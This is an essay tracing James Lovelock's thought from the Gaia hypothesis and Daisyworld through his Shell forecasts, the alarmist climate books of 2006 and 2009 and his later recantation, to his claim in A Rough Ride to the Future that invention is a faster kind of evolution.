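# James Lovelock on technology, intelligence and humanity's future before Novacene

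## Gaia and the early idea that humans are its nervous system

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was a British chemist and inventor who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that self-aware electronic beings, descended from AI systems, would succeed humans as the leading intelligence on Earth and would keep the planet cool for their own sake.

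In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, the journalist Bryan Appleyard recalls reading Lovelock's manuscript, which he helped turn into a book. His first reaction was "Is he deranged?" and his second was "Ah, I see!" The second reaction comes more easily to readers who know Lovelock's early work. In 1966 he was already advising an oil company about the year 2000, and by 1975 he had suggested in print that humans serve as the planet's nervous system.

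### From Mars to a self-regulating Earth

The Gaia hypothesis began as a by-product of the search for life on Mars. Lovelock had invented the electron capture detector, which could find a few molecules of a chemical among a billion others, and in 1961 NASA invited him to help design equipment at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In his 1995 lecture *Human rights are not enough*, Lovelock recalled thinking little of the biologists' plan to have a robot scoop up Martian soil, put it on a culture plate and watch for bacteria. He objected that Martian life might not include bacteria or might have a different biochemistry, and that the robot might land in a barren spot. On Earth, the same experiment would have found nothing on a polar ice cap.

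When the biologists challenged him to do better, he proposed analysing the atmosphere of the whole planet. Undisturbed gases react with one another until they reach equilibrium, when no further reaction is possible. A dead planet's air should be close to equilibrium, but a living planet's air should stay away from it because organisms take raw materials from the air and release their wastes into it. Lovelock and his colleague Dian Hitchcock compared Mars and the Earth. The atmosphere of Mars is mostly carbon dioxide and near equilibrium. The Earth's air holds 21 per cent oxygen and about 1.5 parts per million of methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. Lovelock (1988), in *The Earth as a Living Organism*, likened the Earth's air to the fuel mixture entering a car engine and the air of Mars and Venus to the exhaust. He concluded that Mars was lifeless. NASA,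 which was preparing an expensive mission to look for life there, did not welcome this conclusion.

This evidence shows only that life changes the air. Lovelock went further one afternoon in 1965, when it occurred to him that such an unstable mixture of gases could stay constant only if something regulated it. In *Gas Guzzling Gaia*, the historian Leah Aronowsky (2021) singles out this step from life affecting the atmosphere to life controlling it. It is the weakest step in the argument, because a bath with the tap running and the plug out can also hold a steady level for a while without anyone regulating it.

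Lovelock found a better reason in the Sun's history. Stars brighten as they age, and he learned from astrophysicists that the Sun's output had grown by about 25 per cent since life began. The early Earth should therefore have been too cold for life. Yet apart from ice ages, the planet has stayed habitable throughout, as if it had a thermostat.

A thermostat works by negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that opposes it, as sweating cools an overheated body. This keeps a condition such as temperature within a narrow range, which is called homeostasis. Lovelock's clearest candidate for a planetary case involves carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Volcanoes release the gas, and the weathering of silicate rocks removes it over the long term. With Michael Whitfield and Andrew Watson, he proposed that soil organisms make this weathering at least thirty times faster. In a cold period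 the organisms grow poorly, so carbon dioxide builds up and the world warms. In a hot period they flourish and more carbon dioxide is removed, so the world cools.

The novelist William Golding, his neighbour, suggested naming the idea after Gaia, the Greek goddess of the Earth. Lovelock developed it with the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis. *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (Lovelock and Margulis, 1974) defined Gaia as the biosphere working as "an active adaptive control system able to maintain the Earth in homeostasis". Lovelock later attributed this control to organisms and their material environment together, rather than to life alone. A 1989 abstract that he reproduced in *Scientific papers*, a list on his website, describes the two as evolving in one tightly coupled process, with regulation emerging from the coupling.

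### Doolittle, Dawkins and the daisies

Biologists asked how such a system could have evolved. W. Ford Doolittle argued in 1981 that natural selection cannot favour a behaviour in one species for the benefit of another with which it does not interbreed. Keeping a planet comfortable would therefore take foresight, which algae do not have. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins added that selection needs a population of competitors, some of which fail, and that the Earth has no rival planets whose failures could have shaped it.

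Lovelock had anticipated the difficulty in a 1973 letter to Margulis, quoted by Aronowsky, in which he asked what algae in mid-ocean gained by making volatile sulphur and iodine compounds "for the benefit of us and giraffes". Some critics also objected that the Earth, unlike any organism, does not reproduce. Appleyard reports his reply that an organism four billion years old has no need to. This does not answer Dawkins's objection, because without reproduction there is no selection among planets, and something else must explain the regulation.

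Daisyworld, a computer model that Lovelock and Watson published in 1983, shows where it could come from. In the model, a planet circles a star whose heat output changes slowly. The only life there is two kinds of daisy, dark ones that absorb sunlight and light ones that reflect it. Their growth depends only on temperature.

While the star is faint, dark daisies do better because each warms the patch it stands in. They spread, and the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms. When the star grows hotter, light daisies do better because they keep themselves cool. As they spread, the planet reflects more sunlight, and the temperature stays near the level that suits daisies even though the star is much brighter. Regulation fails only when the star becomes so hot that a planet full of light daisies cannot reflect enough sunlight.

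Daisyworld's temperature is regulated by ordinary selection between plants, without any daisy planning or making a sacrifice, and without a second planet. This answers Doolittle and Dawkins on whether such self-regulation is possible. Highfield, in *A Lifetime Of Work*, credits the model with putting Gaia on a mathematical footing.

Daisyworld does not establish that the Earth works this way. Watson and Lovelock designed its daisies so that the trait that helps the planet first helps the individual daisy, which may not be true of real organisms. Evidence also went against Lovelock's own favourite example. Marine algae give off dimethyl sulphide, a gas that turns into the particles on which cloud droplets form, and clouds cool the Earth. In 1987 he and three colleagues suggested that this process might act as a thermostat. The algae would then need to produce more of the gas as the world warms,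 but Antarctic ice cores indicated the opposite, because the deposits left by the gas declined as the last ice age ended. Fewer clouds in a warmer world would amplify the warming.

Lovelock reported this evidence candidly and then reinterpreted it. He argued that a body with a fever also stops cooling itself, and that perhaps the present warm period is a fever in a planet whose healthy state is an ice age. He added that evidence which seems to contradict a theory is more likely to confirm it eventually, a rule most scientists would not accept. If stability counts as health and instability as illness, it is hard to say what evidence would count against Gaia. To his credit, he went beyond the metaphor and built a model with Lee Kump in which land plants grow best at 18°C and marine algae do well only in seas below about 10°C. The model predicted that regulation would work in cold periods and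 break down in warm ones.

Others' verdicts on Gaia have been mixed. *Unlocking Lovelock?* (Carlyle, 2014) cites a 2001 declaration by the World Climate Research Programme and other bodies that the Earth behaves as a single self-regulating system. It also cites a 2013 book-length review by the Earth system scientist Toby Tyrrell, who found no proven mechanism and abundant evidence of past instability, and recommended rejecting the hypothesis. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later denied that the Earth is an organism at all. Lovelock's ideas about technology require the Earth to have some regulation that humans could damage or assist, but they don't require the strongest version of Gaia.

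### Forecasts for Shell

Lovelock paid for his independence partly by consulting for the oil company Shell. In 1965 its executives asked a range of experts what the world would be like in 2000. Most of them predicted technology that Aitkenhead (2008), in *Enjoy life while you can*, calls fanciful, including fusion-powered hovercraft. Lovelock told the executives the main problem would be the environment, and that it would be bad enough to hurt their business.

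He set out his forecast in a 1966 paper, "Some thoughts on the year 2000". He expected much denser cities, according to a Newsweek profile, and he expected Shell to earn a good deal of its money from "the avoidance of ecological disaster". Carlyle says he went further and suggested that this might become the company's major activity, but notes that Shell was instead making a fortune from Canadian tar sands. Lovelock correctly foresaw the ecological trouble but was wrong about who would profit from preventing it. He also assumed, as he did all his life, that engineers and companies would deal with an ecological crisis and that industry did not have to be dismantled first.

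This document is easy to confuse with another from the same year, a confidential report on the atmospheric effects of burning fossil fuel that Lovelock sent to Shell in June 1966. DeSmog's *The Lovelock Papers* (2026) reproduces it in full. Lovelock thought it almost certain that the climate was worsening, and probable that combustion was responsible. Temperatures had been falling since about 1940, and Aronowsky shows that he had in mind further cooling, caused by haze from sulphur pollution. He remarked that this cooling would help sales of heating fuel. DeSmog is therefore only partly right to present the report as an early warning about global warming.

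Three more reports followed. In the second, from November 1966, he warned that a small disturbance of the system formed by life and the atmosphere could produce an irreversible step "of great magnitude". By the end of 1968, before he had named this system Gaia, he had finished the fourth, in which he considered deliberately adjusting the climate (geoengineering) as a possible remedy. He told Victor Rothschild, who ran Shell's research, that the attempt was "rash" because the problem was so complex and long-term.

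Gaia at first made Lovelock more relaxed about pollution. In 1971 he proposed that the sulphur gas from algae might be the ecosystem's way of neutralising the warming from carbon dioxide. He also took comfort from the peppered moth, which had changed colour to match sooty trees, reasoning that the ecosystem might adapt as quickly. In 1975 he told a US congressional hearing that natural sources supplied three quarters of the chlorine in the atmosphere. This evidence suited the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that chemists had just said, correctly, were destroying the ozone layer. Carlyle notes, following Tyrrell, that Lovelock resisted the chemists' conclusion until a few months before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

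Aronowsky argues that this picture of a resilient, self-correcting climate later made one kind of climate denial thinkable. Jonathan Watts, whose biography *The Many Lives of James Lovelock* appeared in 2024, told DeSmog that a theory of a self-regulating Earth was "very convenient for Shell" because it served as an argument against government regulation. Lovelock's insight of 1965 came from his work for NASA, so Shell's money does not explain the idea's origin, but it may help explain why he spent the next decade looking for reasons pollution would do little harm.

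### The central nervous system

Gaia reached a wide public in February 1975 through "The quest for Gaia", a cover article in *New Scientist* by Lovelock and Sidney Epton, a manager at Shell. By Lovelock's account, Epton initiated it. They compared the proposition that life exists because conditions on Earth happen to suit it with the proposition that life sets those conditions and maintains them. They also asked whether human activity could narrow the system's options until it lost control.

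They closed with what they called "one more speculation", which the University of Bath's *Remembering James Lovelock* quotes at length. They wrote that people need Gaia, and asked whether Gaia could do without people. In their view, humanity gives Gaia "the equivalent of a central nervous system", an awareness of herself and the universe, and a rudimentary ability to anticipate threats and guard against them. Their example was an asteroid the size of Icarus, about a kilometre across, which they thought human technology could just about deflect. They suggested that humans had perhaps been acquiring, as they evolved, the knowledge and skills that Gaia needs to survive.

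The asteroid is a good example because feedback of the Daisyworld kind responds to a change only once it has begun, so it cannot respond to a collision that is still ten years off. Responding in advance requires someone who can calculate an orbit and build a rocket. Intelligence would therefore give the planet an ability it had lacked for more than three billion years.

The closing suggestion, that humans evolved these skills because Gaia needed them, is a much stronger claim. Doolittle would object to exactly this kind of reasoning from purpose. Lovelock later insisted that Gaia involved no foresight or planning, and Daisyworld showed that temperature regulation could work without either. Nothing comparable supports the idea that evolution was preparing a guardian. A more modest claim survives, that humans happen to be able to do something useful for the rest of life if they choose. The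 University of Bath tribute asks whether a species that behaves as ours does is more like a seriously infected nervous system than a healthy one.

Lovelock and Epton also did not mean that humans should take charge. Appleyard recounts that in the same article they rejected "19th-century technocratic thinking" and the idea of a battle against nature, and called for peace with Gaia "on her terms".

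*Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth* (1979) brought both lines of thought together. Lovelock wrote that pollution is "as natural to Gaia as is breathing to ourselves", and in the epilogue he returned to the nervous system. He wrote that human inventiveness and communications had widened Gaia's range of perception, and that through people she had become aware of herself. Both claims assume that humans are wholly a part of the living system, so that their factory smoke is one of its wastes and their telescopes are among its sense organs. He later lost most of his calm about pollution, but he made the nervous-system claim again in 2006.

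Lovelock was already losing this calm in the 1980s. In a 1985 lecture for Shell that DeSmog found in his papers, he warned that the planet might shift to a state in which humans were "no longer a favored species". Three years later, in *The Earth as a Living Organism*, he wrote that if the Earth's own regulation faltered, people would become the "physicians and nurses of a geriatric planet", forever seeking new technologies to supply what Gaia had until recently provided freely. He had suggested in 1975 that humans might have evolved to guard the planet, but now he described that role as, in some ways, the worse of the fates in store for them.

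## The climate books of 2006 and 2009: technology for a retreat

*The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever* (2006) appeared in the *Independent* on 16 January, just over two weeks before Penguin published *The Revenge of Gaia*. In it, Lovelock called himself a planetary physician with bad news. He predicted that during the century the temperature would rise by 8°C in temperate regions and 5°C in the tropics. Billions of people would die, and "the few breeding pairs of people that survive" would live in the Arctic. He wrote that the fever might last 100,000 years.

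Lovelock had argued in the 1970s that pollution would do little harm. He still believed in Gaia, but he now thought that the Earth's regulation was failing. Brian Hayes, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2006), remarked that one might expect a believer in a self-stabilising planet to worry less than other people. Lovelock's answer was that regulation has a limit even in Daisyworld. Once heat has killed the daisies, the model "swiftly drops to the equilibrium state of the dead planet".

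### The feedbacks and the critics

Lovelock feared feedbacks that strengthen a change instead of opposing it. In the sea, warm surface water floats on colder water, keeping the nutrients below. Algae at the surface starve, so they take up less carbon dioxide and give off less of the gas that seeds clouds, and the sea warms further. On land, warm soil dries out and supports either scrub or rainforest. Rainforest depends on recycling its own rain, so a little more heat could destroy the forest. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. By Lovelock's figure, people had also depleted 40 per cent of the Earth's surface to feed themselves, and that area no longer helped to regulate the planet.

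Industrial haze was offsetting part of the warming by reflecting sunlight. The haze would clear within days if the smoke stopped, so Lovelock called the present "a fool's climate".

In a 2007 interview, which he excerpts on the *In the media* page of his website, he also compared the present with a precedent, the beginning of the Eocene 55 million years ago, when about two trillion tons of carbon dioxide entered the air over some 10,000 years. He wrote in the *Independent* that the planet had been in such a state before and had taken more than 100,000 years to recover.

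These are reasons to expect warming to cause more warming, but they do not establish a rise of 8°C, a date or a death toll. The climate scientist David Archer (2006), in *James Lovelock's Gloomy Vision*, found no specific mechanism for the downfall of civilisation in the book, only "a gut feeling of approaching catastrophe" supported by analogies with failing kidneys. He also doubted some of the biology. Carbon isotopes from the deep ocean indicate that living things held less carbon in the last ice age than they do now, which is unexpected if Gaia is healthy during an ice age. Archer also argued that life can influence rock weathering, the main long-term control on carbon dioxide, but is not essential to it.

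Archer knew of no climate model that produced a collapse on this scale. He thought most working scientists would put the odds low, but he did not think them negligible. The economist William Nordhaus had polled climate scientists on the chance of a lasting economic loss as large as the Great Depression, and they put it at a few per cent. That small chance was the largest single cost in Nordhaus's analysis of climate change.

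Hayes's complaint that the predictions were "wildly overconfident" is harder to answer. Lovelock insisted that systems full of feedbacks are very difficult to understand, yet he predicted in detail how the climate, ecosystems and human societies would respond. If the system is as hard to predict as he believed, his forecast should have covered a wider range of outcomes, both better and worse.

### A powered descent

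Lovelock's prescriptions take up nearly half of the book. He thought it was too late for sustainable development and proposed a sustainable retreat, an orderly withdrawal to a smaller, better protected civilisation. Camilla Toulmin reports in *James Lovelock and Gaia's revenge* that he took the idea from generals who know when to pull back.

The retreat would need a great deal of technology. Lovelock wrote in the *Independent* that civilisation runs on energy and "we cannot turn it off without crashing", so it needs "a powered descent". He wanted the power to come from nuclear reactors, arguing that no other source could replace fossil fuels in time and that wind farms and biofuel crops would take land Britain could not spare. Toulmin also cites Lovelock's safety figures, which show nuclear energy killing forty times fewer people per unit of power than coal, oil and hydropower. Lovelock dismissed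 the fear of nuclear waste as "a nightmare fantasy". The Conservative politician David Davis wrote in the *Spectator* that Lovelock had told him a British nuclear project took fifteen years, only five of which were spent on building.

Building enough nuclear reactors would have been difficult. In the discussion below Archer's review, another RealClimate writer cited a nuclear industry proposal to stop global warming with 9,000 new power stations by 2040. This would have required opening about 300 a year, many of them in countries where a reactor raises worries about nuclear weapons.

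According to Prospect's review, *The Lovelock apocalypse* (2006), Lovelock wanted factories to grow food by tissue culture, feeding the cells synthetic amino acids and sugars. Hayes says the eventual aim was to abandon agriculture altogether. Of Lovelock's recommendations, this one depends most on Gaia. If forests and other wild ecosystems keep the planet cool, farmland reduces that cooling, and organic farming reduces it more because it needs more land for the same harvest. If ecosystems regulate the climate less strongly than Lovelock thought, there is less reason to give up farming, though factory food could still spare wildlife.

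Lovelock also wanted to replace jet airliners with a new generation of sailing ships, an idea that Prospect's reviewer thought ignored economics. In case the retreat failed, he proposed leaving survival manuals in the Arctic for the last humans. The manuals would be printed on paper, which can be read without electricity.

Toulmin's main objection was political. Rationing and emergency planning on this scale would require something like a wartime government, and she asked whether anyone could count on getting a benevolent dictator. Lovelock's preference for national self-protection over international agreements is also a problem because a country that grows its own food and builds its own reactors still shares its atmosphere with everyone else.

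### Pipes, haze and nineteenth-century medicine

Lovelock was also willing to consider cooling the planet directly. Prospect mentions that he approved of sunshields in space. In *The Vanishing Face of Gaia* (2009) he discussed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. He wrote that global warming then "appeared to halt for the next 3 years", in a passage quoted in Green Prophet's *Scientist, Environmentalist and Eco-Prophet James Lovelock Issues A Final Warning* (2009). Aircraft could produce the same effect deliberately, but the haze would need constant renewal.

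Lovelock's own proposal, made in a September 2007 letter to *Nature* with Chris Rapley, the head of London's Science Museum, was to put vertical pipes in the ocean. ENN's *Gaia Guru Urges Ocean Pipes To Fix Earth's Climate* says they would be 100 to 200 metres long and 10 metres wide. Waves would pump deep water up the pipes, and its nutrients would feed algae at the surface. The algae would absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon would sink when they died. They would also produce dimethyl sulphide, the gas in the cloud thermostat that Lovelock and his colleagues had proposed in 1987. The pipes were therefore meant to counter one of the feedbacks he feared most, in which algae starve as the sea warms.

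Lovelock told Live Science, for its article *Global Warming Fix*, that rival schemes would probably work but would only "buy you time", because in them humans cured the Earth instead of letting it cure itself. He and Rapley acknowledged that the pipes might fail because of engineering or cost. A more basic problem is that deep water is rich in carbon dioxide as well as nutrients and releases some of the gas at the surface, so the algae would have to remove more than the pipes brought up. The National Oceanography Centre notes that the proposal omitted this, and that the pipes could even increase the carbon dioxide in the air.

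A year later Lovelock was more cautious. His paper for the Royal Society, whose abstract appears in the Environmental Chemistry Group's *A geophysiologist's thoughts on geoengineering*, compares geoengineering to nineteenth-century medicine, when doctors had a few treatments that worked but little idea of how the body functioned. As Henderson (2008) reported in *Lovelock Warns that Geo-Engineering Would Likely Backfire*, Lovelock noted that a stratospheric haze would do nothing to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. He also asked whether humans were "sufficiently talented" to take on the possibly permanent job of keeping the Earth in homeostasis.

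### A nervous system that must not take charge

The same doubt is hard to reconcile with the end of the 2006 essay, where Lovelock returned to his 1975 idea that humans are the planet's nervous system. "Through us, Gaia has seen herself from space", he wrote, and people should be "the heart and mind of the Earth, not its malady". Yet earlier in the essay he had called the attempt to run the planet "the worst form of slavery". Toulmin noticed a similar problem in the book, where Lovelock criticises people for thinking of themselves as stewards of the Earth and then advises them to become stewards.

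Lovelock's comparison with kidney disease partly resolves this. Healthy kidneys regulate the salt in the blood without any conscious decision. A patient whose kidneys have failed must manage salt, water and protein every day with the help of a machine, and the result is worse. A person can still notice that they are being poisoned and stop taking the poison. On this reading, humanity's task is to foresee the damage and stop causing it, while forests and algae do the regulating. Nuclear power and factory food fit this role because they would reduce what people take from the living system. A sunshade in space does not, because someone must keep it working for as long as the carbon dioxide remains.

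The metaphor is imperfect, because an animal's nervous system does help to control its temperature. Lovelock also argued against people running the Earth both because it would be a burden and because he doubted their ability. He had warned long before, in a passage that Grist reprints, that people might wake to find they had "the permanent lifelong job of planetary maintenance engineer". That burden would remain however clever the engineers were. But he also said in 2006 that people would soon find the task impossible, and in 2008 that they might lack the talent for it. These remarks concern human limits, so they leave open the possibility that a more capable mind could do the job.

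### The limits of human intelligence

By 2009 Lovelock expected people to respond to the danger badly as well as late. In *The Vanishing Face of Gaia*, as Green Prophet quotes it, the gravest threats come indirectly, through "starvation, competition for space and resources, and tribal war". He warned that the planet might "massively and cruelly cull us" if people failed to curb the heating. He accused scientists of preferring their peers' judgement to nature's, and argued that official forecasts of sea level, sea temperature and Arctic ice had been badly wrong. He recommended observing more and trusting models less. That advice is reasonable, but it does not support a precise forecast of his own.

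Lovelock had already suggested that the human mind was partly to blame. A review titled *James Lovelock* in the *British Journal of General Practice* quotes him as writing that ideas such as God and Gaia do not fit into "the limited space of our conscious minds", and reports that he described humans as tribal carnivores. In a *Guardian* interview of March 2010, extracted on his website, he said people had not yet evolved to be "clever enough" to handle a problem as complex as climate change.

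Lovelock told Mike Wade (2008) that he expected Americans to move into Canada and Russians into a warming Siberia, but he denied that this was a pessimistic view. He said humans were "not the end product of evolution" and had "a lot more steps to make". He hoped, then, that the survivors' descendants would understand the planet better than their ancestors had.

Neither book is known for predicting that machines would succeed humans, and reviewers reported no such prediction. Prospect's reviewer mentioned forecasts that people would soon be "more machine than meat", but only in a list of concerns that Lovelock thought insignificant beside climate change. In these years he wanted technology to keep a human civilisation alive, and he hoped human evolution would bring greater intelligence.

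### "Over the top"

Lovelock withdrew his forecast within a decade. In April 2012 he told msnbc.com that he had been "alarmist". Two years later he told *Nature* that *The Revenge of Gaia* was "over the top", in an interview republished as Scientific American's *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career* (2014). He explained that ice cores had shown temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together so closely that one could draw a straight line between them, and it was tempting to use it to predict how hot a given year would be. He said everyone had forgotten the ocean, which by his figure stores a thousand times as much heat as the air and the land surface.

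The explanation is partly right. The ice cores record changes over thousands of years, so a line drawn through their data can't show when a rise in carbon dioxide will cause warming. The ocean's slow warming is a good reason to expect that warming later, but not to expect much less of it in the end, because the ocean keeps heating until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives. Not everyone had forgotten the ocean's heat storage, since climate models already included it in 2006.

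He went further in *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014). Matt Ridley, in *James Lovelock recants his alarmism*, quotes him as saying that he had "tended to exaggerate the immediacy of global warming" and that the world had "hardly warmed at all since the millennium". Ridley, who had long argued that others exaggerated the danger, welcomed him as a convert. But Lovelock told *Nature* that year that he still recommended the retreat, along with nuclear power. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had not changed his mind about nuclear power, because he knew of no one killed by the reactors, while the earthquake and tsunami had killed thousands.

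By 2016 Lovelock had gone too far in the other direction. In a *Guardian* interview better known for its prediction about robots, he said that carbon dioxide was rising "nowhere near as fast" as scientists had expected, and that anyone who forecast more than five or ten years ahead was "a bit of an idiot". Science Feedback's *Analysis of "James Lovelock"* collected responses from climate scientists, who gave the article a credibility score of −1.4 on a scale from −2 to +2. Ken Caldeira called the claim about carbon dioxide "just plain wrong". Zeke Hausfather showed that the gas had risen slightly faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had projected in its fourth report. To counter Lovelock's dismissal of long-range forecasts, he cited one from 1981, in which James Hansen and colleagues predicted 0.4°C of warming by 2010. The actual figure was about 0.5°C. Hausfather thought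 Lovelock had swapped one extreme position for its opposite, with little evidence for either.

The United Nations Environment Programme's latest projections, from October 2026, lie between the two. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the world is about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation and is heading for 2.8°C by 2100 on its present course, or 2.6°C if every country keeps its promises. The comparison is rough because Lovelock's figures were for regions and these are global averages. But even his 5°C for the tropics is nearly twice the higher UN figure, and he was counting from a world that had already warmed.

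His political forecast has held up better. In 2006 he wrote that he could not see the United States, China or India cutting back in time. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and the United States increased its emissions more than any other country. Limiting peak warming to between 1.7 and 1.8°C would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, and governments have promised cuts of between 11 and 15 per cent.

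## A Rough Ride to the Future: invention as a faster kind of evolution

In *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014), Lovelock admitted he had exaggerated how soon the worst effects of global warming would come, and gave a new account of how the warming began. He traced it to 1712, when Thomas Newcomen, a blacksmith from Devon, built the first practical steam engine. Lovelock thought Newcomen had unknowingly started "accelerated evolution", in which human invention changes the planet about a million times faster than natural selection does. Penguin's summary of the book pairs this with the idea that humanity could become the intelligent part of Gaia.

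### An engine that dug its own fuel

Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The engine burned coal and, by draining mines, let people dig more of it. This is a positive feedback, the opposite of how a thermostat works. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes how this feedback grew as more efficient engines came to power trains and steamships.

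Lovelock dated the Anthropocene, the period of large human influence on the Earth, from Newcomen's engine, although farming had changed the land long before. His reason was energy. The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* explains that incoming sunshine had until then set the pace for the rest of nature. Coal, which is sunlight that plants stored millions of years ago, gave people far more power than wood or wind. Ridley thinks Lovelock missed that people had long had heat from wood and motion from wind and oxen, but before Newcomen had turned heat into work only in the barrel of a gun.

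Lovelock wondered whether all this energy had pushed evolution into a different mode. The Kirkus review of *A Rough Ride to the Future* quotes his comparison with "a flute that changes its pitch when blown harder". Blowing harder makes a flute louder up to a point, and then the note jumps.

Lovelock called the process evolution because inventions, like organisms, descend from earlier versions. Engineers alter an existing design, people keep the versions that work, and other engineers copy those. Poole (2014) reports in *The Gaia guy* that Lovelock attributed the speed to human selection. This selection makes the process more like dog breeding than natural selection.

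Inventors can also set out to solve a problem, and here Lovelock took the comparison with evolution too far. Friends of Darwin's *Book review* objects to a passage in which he proposes that new species also appear in response to need. Someone may invent a pump because a mine has flooded, but a drought only favours finches that already have stronger beaks; it doesn't cause the mutations that produce them.

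Lovelock saw no reason for guilt about this. Godfrey-Smith quotes him as writing that people had inadvertently been "the catalyst of the reaction" between coal and oxygen. A catalyst speeds up a reaction that is already possible. Living things had buried the carbon and filled the air with oxygen, so any animal clever enough to bring the two together was likely to do so. Penguin compares humans with the early photosynthesisers, which transformed the atmosphere about 3.4 billion years ago, and urges readers to prepare for change instead of feeling guilty.

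This argument excuses Newcomen, who couldn't have known what he was starting, but it is a much weaker defence of people who have burned coal since the 1960s. In 1966 Lovelock himself warned Shell about burning fuel, and people, unlike catalysts, can read a report and decide to stop.

### The factor of a million

In the book, as The Earthbound Report quotes it, Lovelock wrote that the new process "soon became one million times faster" than natural selection. Taken literally, this means that invention does in two years what natural selection does in two million. When he talked to Newsweek in 2015, he pointed to Moore's law, the observation that computing power has doubled roughly every two years for half a century. Moore's law can't show how fast machines were changing soon after 1712, and it describes only one trait of a machine famous for improving quickly. The comparison also requires a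 rate for natural selection, which depends heavily on the length of time over which it is measured.

Biologists measure rates of evolution in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years. If a trait goes from x₁ to x₂ in t million years, its rate is ln(x₂/x₁) divided by t. A trait that doubles in two years changes at about 347,000 darwins.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used this unit to compare 573 rates of change from the archaeological record with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. The archaeological rates covered traits such as the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. The highest rate, about 615,000 darwins, was for iron and steel projectile points from Saskatchewan, and is faster than Moore's law. The fastest animal trait reached about 298,000 darwins, about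 half that rate.

Projectile points could not keep changing at that speed for long. In both groups, the measured rate falls as the interval grows. A beak may grow during a run of dry years and shrink again in wet ones, so measurements over a long interval average out changes that appear over a short one. Many traits also settle near a size that works and stay there. Archaeologists often measure recent periods over shorter intervals, which Perreault notes is part of the reason recent technology seems to change faster than ancient technology.

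He therefore fitted a line to each group and compared them over equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts typically changed by 2.2 per cent and animals by 1.4 per cent, so artefacts changed about one and a half times as fast. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42 and 6 per cent, and artefacts changed 5.7 times as fast.

The same lines show how someone could arrive at a factor of a million. Over a million years, a typical animal trait changes at only about 0.25 darwins. Dividing the rate for Moore's law by that figure gives 1.4 million, but this compares two years of computing with a million years of biology. Over two years, the line for animals gives about 8,300 darwins, which makes computing roughly 40 times faster, rising to roughly 500 times over fifty years of steady doubling. Moore's law would have to hold for some 670,000 years before a comparison over equal intervals gave a factor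 of a million. Using equal intervals is fairer, but the comparison is still rough because computing power is not a length or a thickness.

A later study found an even smaller difference. In *The pace of modern culture* (2020), Lambert and colleagues tracked modern products instead of ancient ones. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists their material:

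- 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010
- 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles published in the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008

For each group they followed many traits over time, such as loud guitars in songs and the distance between a car's wheels. They compared the results with long field studies of Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. Culture and animals changed at about the same pace. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, suggested that people like only a moderate amount of novelty, so fashions fluctuate around a slowly moving average.

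The study left out computers, the machines that matter most to Lovelock, but Leroi told Inside Science in *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that they would "almost certainly" prove to be evolving very fast compared with organisms. Perreault objected that the animals in the study breed about once a year. He thought culture should be compared with a species that reproduces as slowly as humans do, and Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural products evolve faster than human biology. Perreault's own data may understate culture's speed, because archaeologists often can't tell a sudden change of style from the arrival of a different people.

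The apparent speed of cultural change also depends on how we measure time. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) suggests counting contacts between people instead of years. A modern year contains far more contacts than a Neolithic one, so modern change would look much slower by this measure. The pace of natural selection also varies. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks discusses a study of more than 15,000 ancient genomes. It found over 400 genetic variants that selection had favoured in western Eurasia during the past 10,000 years, which Hawks and the researchers interpret as an acceleration.

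The factor of a million therefore doesn't measure anything in particular, but Lovelock's broader claim, that invention is faster than natural selection, doesn't depend on it. People can pass an invention to strangers within days, while genes go mostly from parent to offspring. An inventor also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. Even if invention were only fifty times faster, it could still change the climate before a forest had time to adapt.

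### Harvesting information

Lovelock had called humans Gaia's nervous system in 1975 and again in 2006. In 2014 he gave them a larger role. "Our intelligence is a property of the Earth", he wrote in a passage quoted by Resurgence, and this was why he thought human survival mattered. He thought people might help the Earth become "an intelligent planet more capable of self-regulation". In one description of the book, Penguin goes further and calls humanity the "directing intelligence" of Gaia. This fits badly with the rest of the book, in which, according to Poole, Lovelock still thought geoengineering was beyond human ability.

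Lovelock told Newsweek that people might be as important to Gaia as the first photosynthesisers, because they were "the first species to harvest information". The comparison is attractive because photosynthesis let life use energy that had previously gone to waste, and science might do the same for information.

As stated, though, the claim is wrong. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is using information about its surroundings, and some bacteria can learn and remember. Humans differ from bacteria in how much information they can store outside their bodies and add to over generations. Lovelock's claim holds if "harvesting" information means accumulating it in this way. Even then, knowing more about the planet doesn't by itself make the planet better regulated.

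### Cities as nests

Lovelock's plan for using this intelligence was surprisingly modest. He wanted people to move into dense cities, keep those cool, and leave the rest of the Earth to regulate itself. He thought this would be far easier than controlling the whole planet's temperature. The plan was a new form of the sustainable retreat he had proposed in 2006.

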